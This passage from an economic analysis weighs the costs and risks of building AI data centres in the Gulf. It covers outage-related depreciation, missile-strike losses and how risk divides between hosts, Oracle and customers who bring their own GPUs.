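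The actual premiums are not public, and neither is the price of the protection the UAE is considering. Splitting one campus into several sites would also raise costs, since each site needs its own grid connection, backup equipment and guards.

A long outage would be expensive even if the chips were undamaged. If a 100 MW AI site stopped for six months, which is shorter than the disruption at Amazon's Gulf regions, its equipment would lose about $420 million worth of working life. That is more than ten years of the UAE savings. A strike that destroyed the equipment would cost ten times as much as the outage.

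Low costs are a weak reason for Oracle to choose the Gulf over the United States. Better reasons are local customers who must keep their data in the country and a host or government willing to take on much of the risk. If a missile hit an uninsured data centre, the host would normally bear the loss of the building, and the owner of the chips would bear the much larger loss of the equipment. A customer that brings its own GPUs to Abu Dhabi may save Oracle billions of dollars at the start, but it would normally take on that larger risk unless its contract assigns the loss to someone else.
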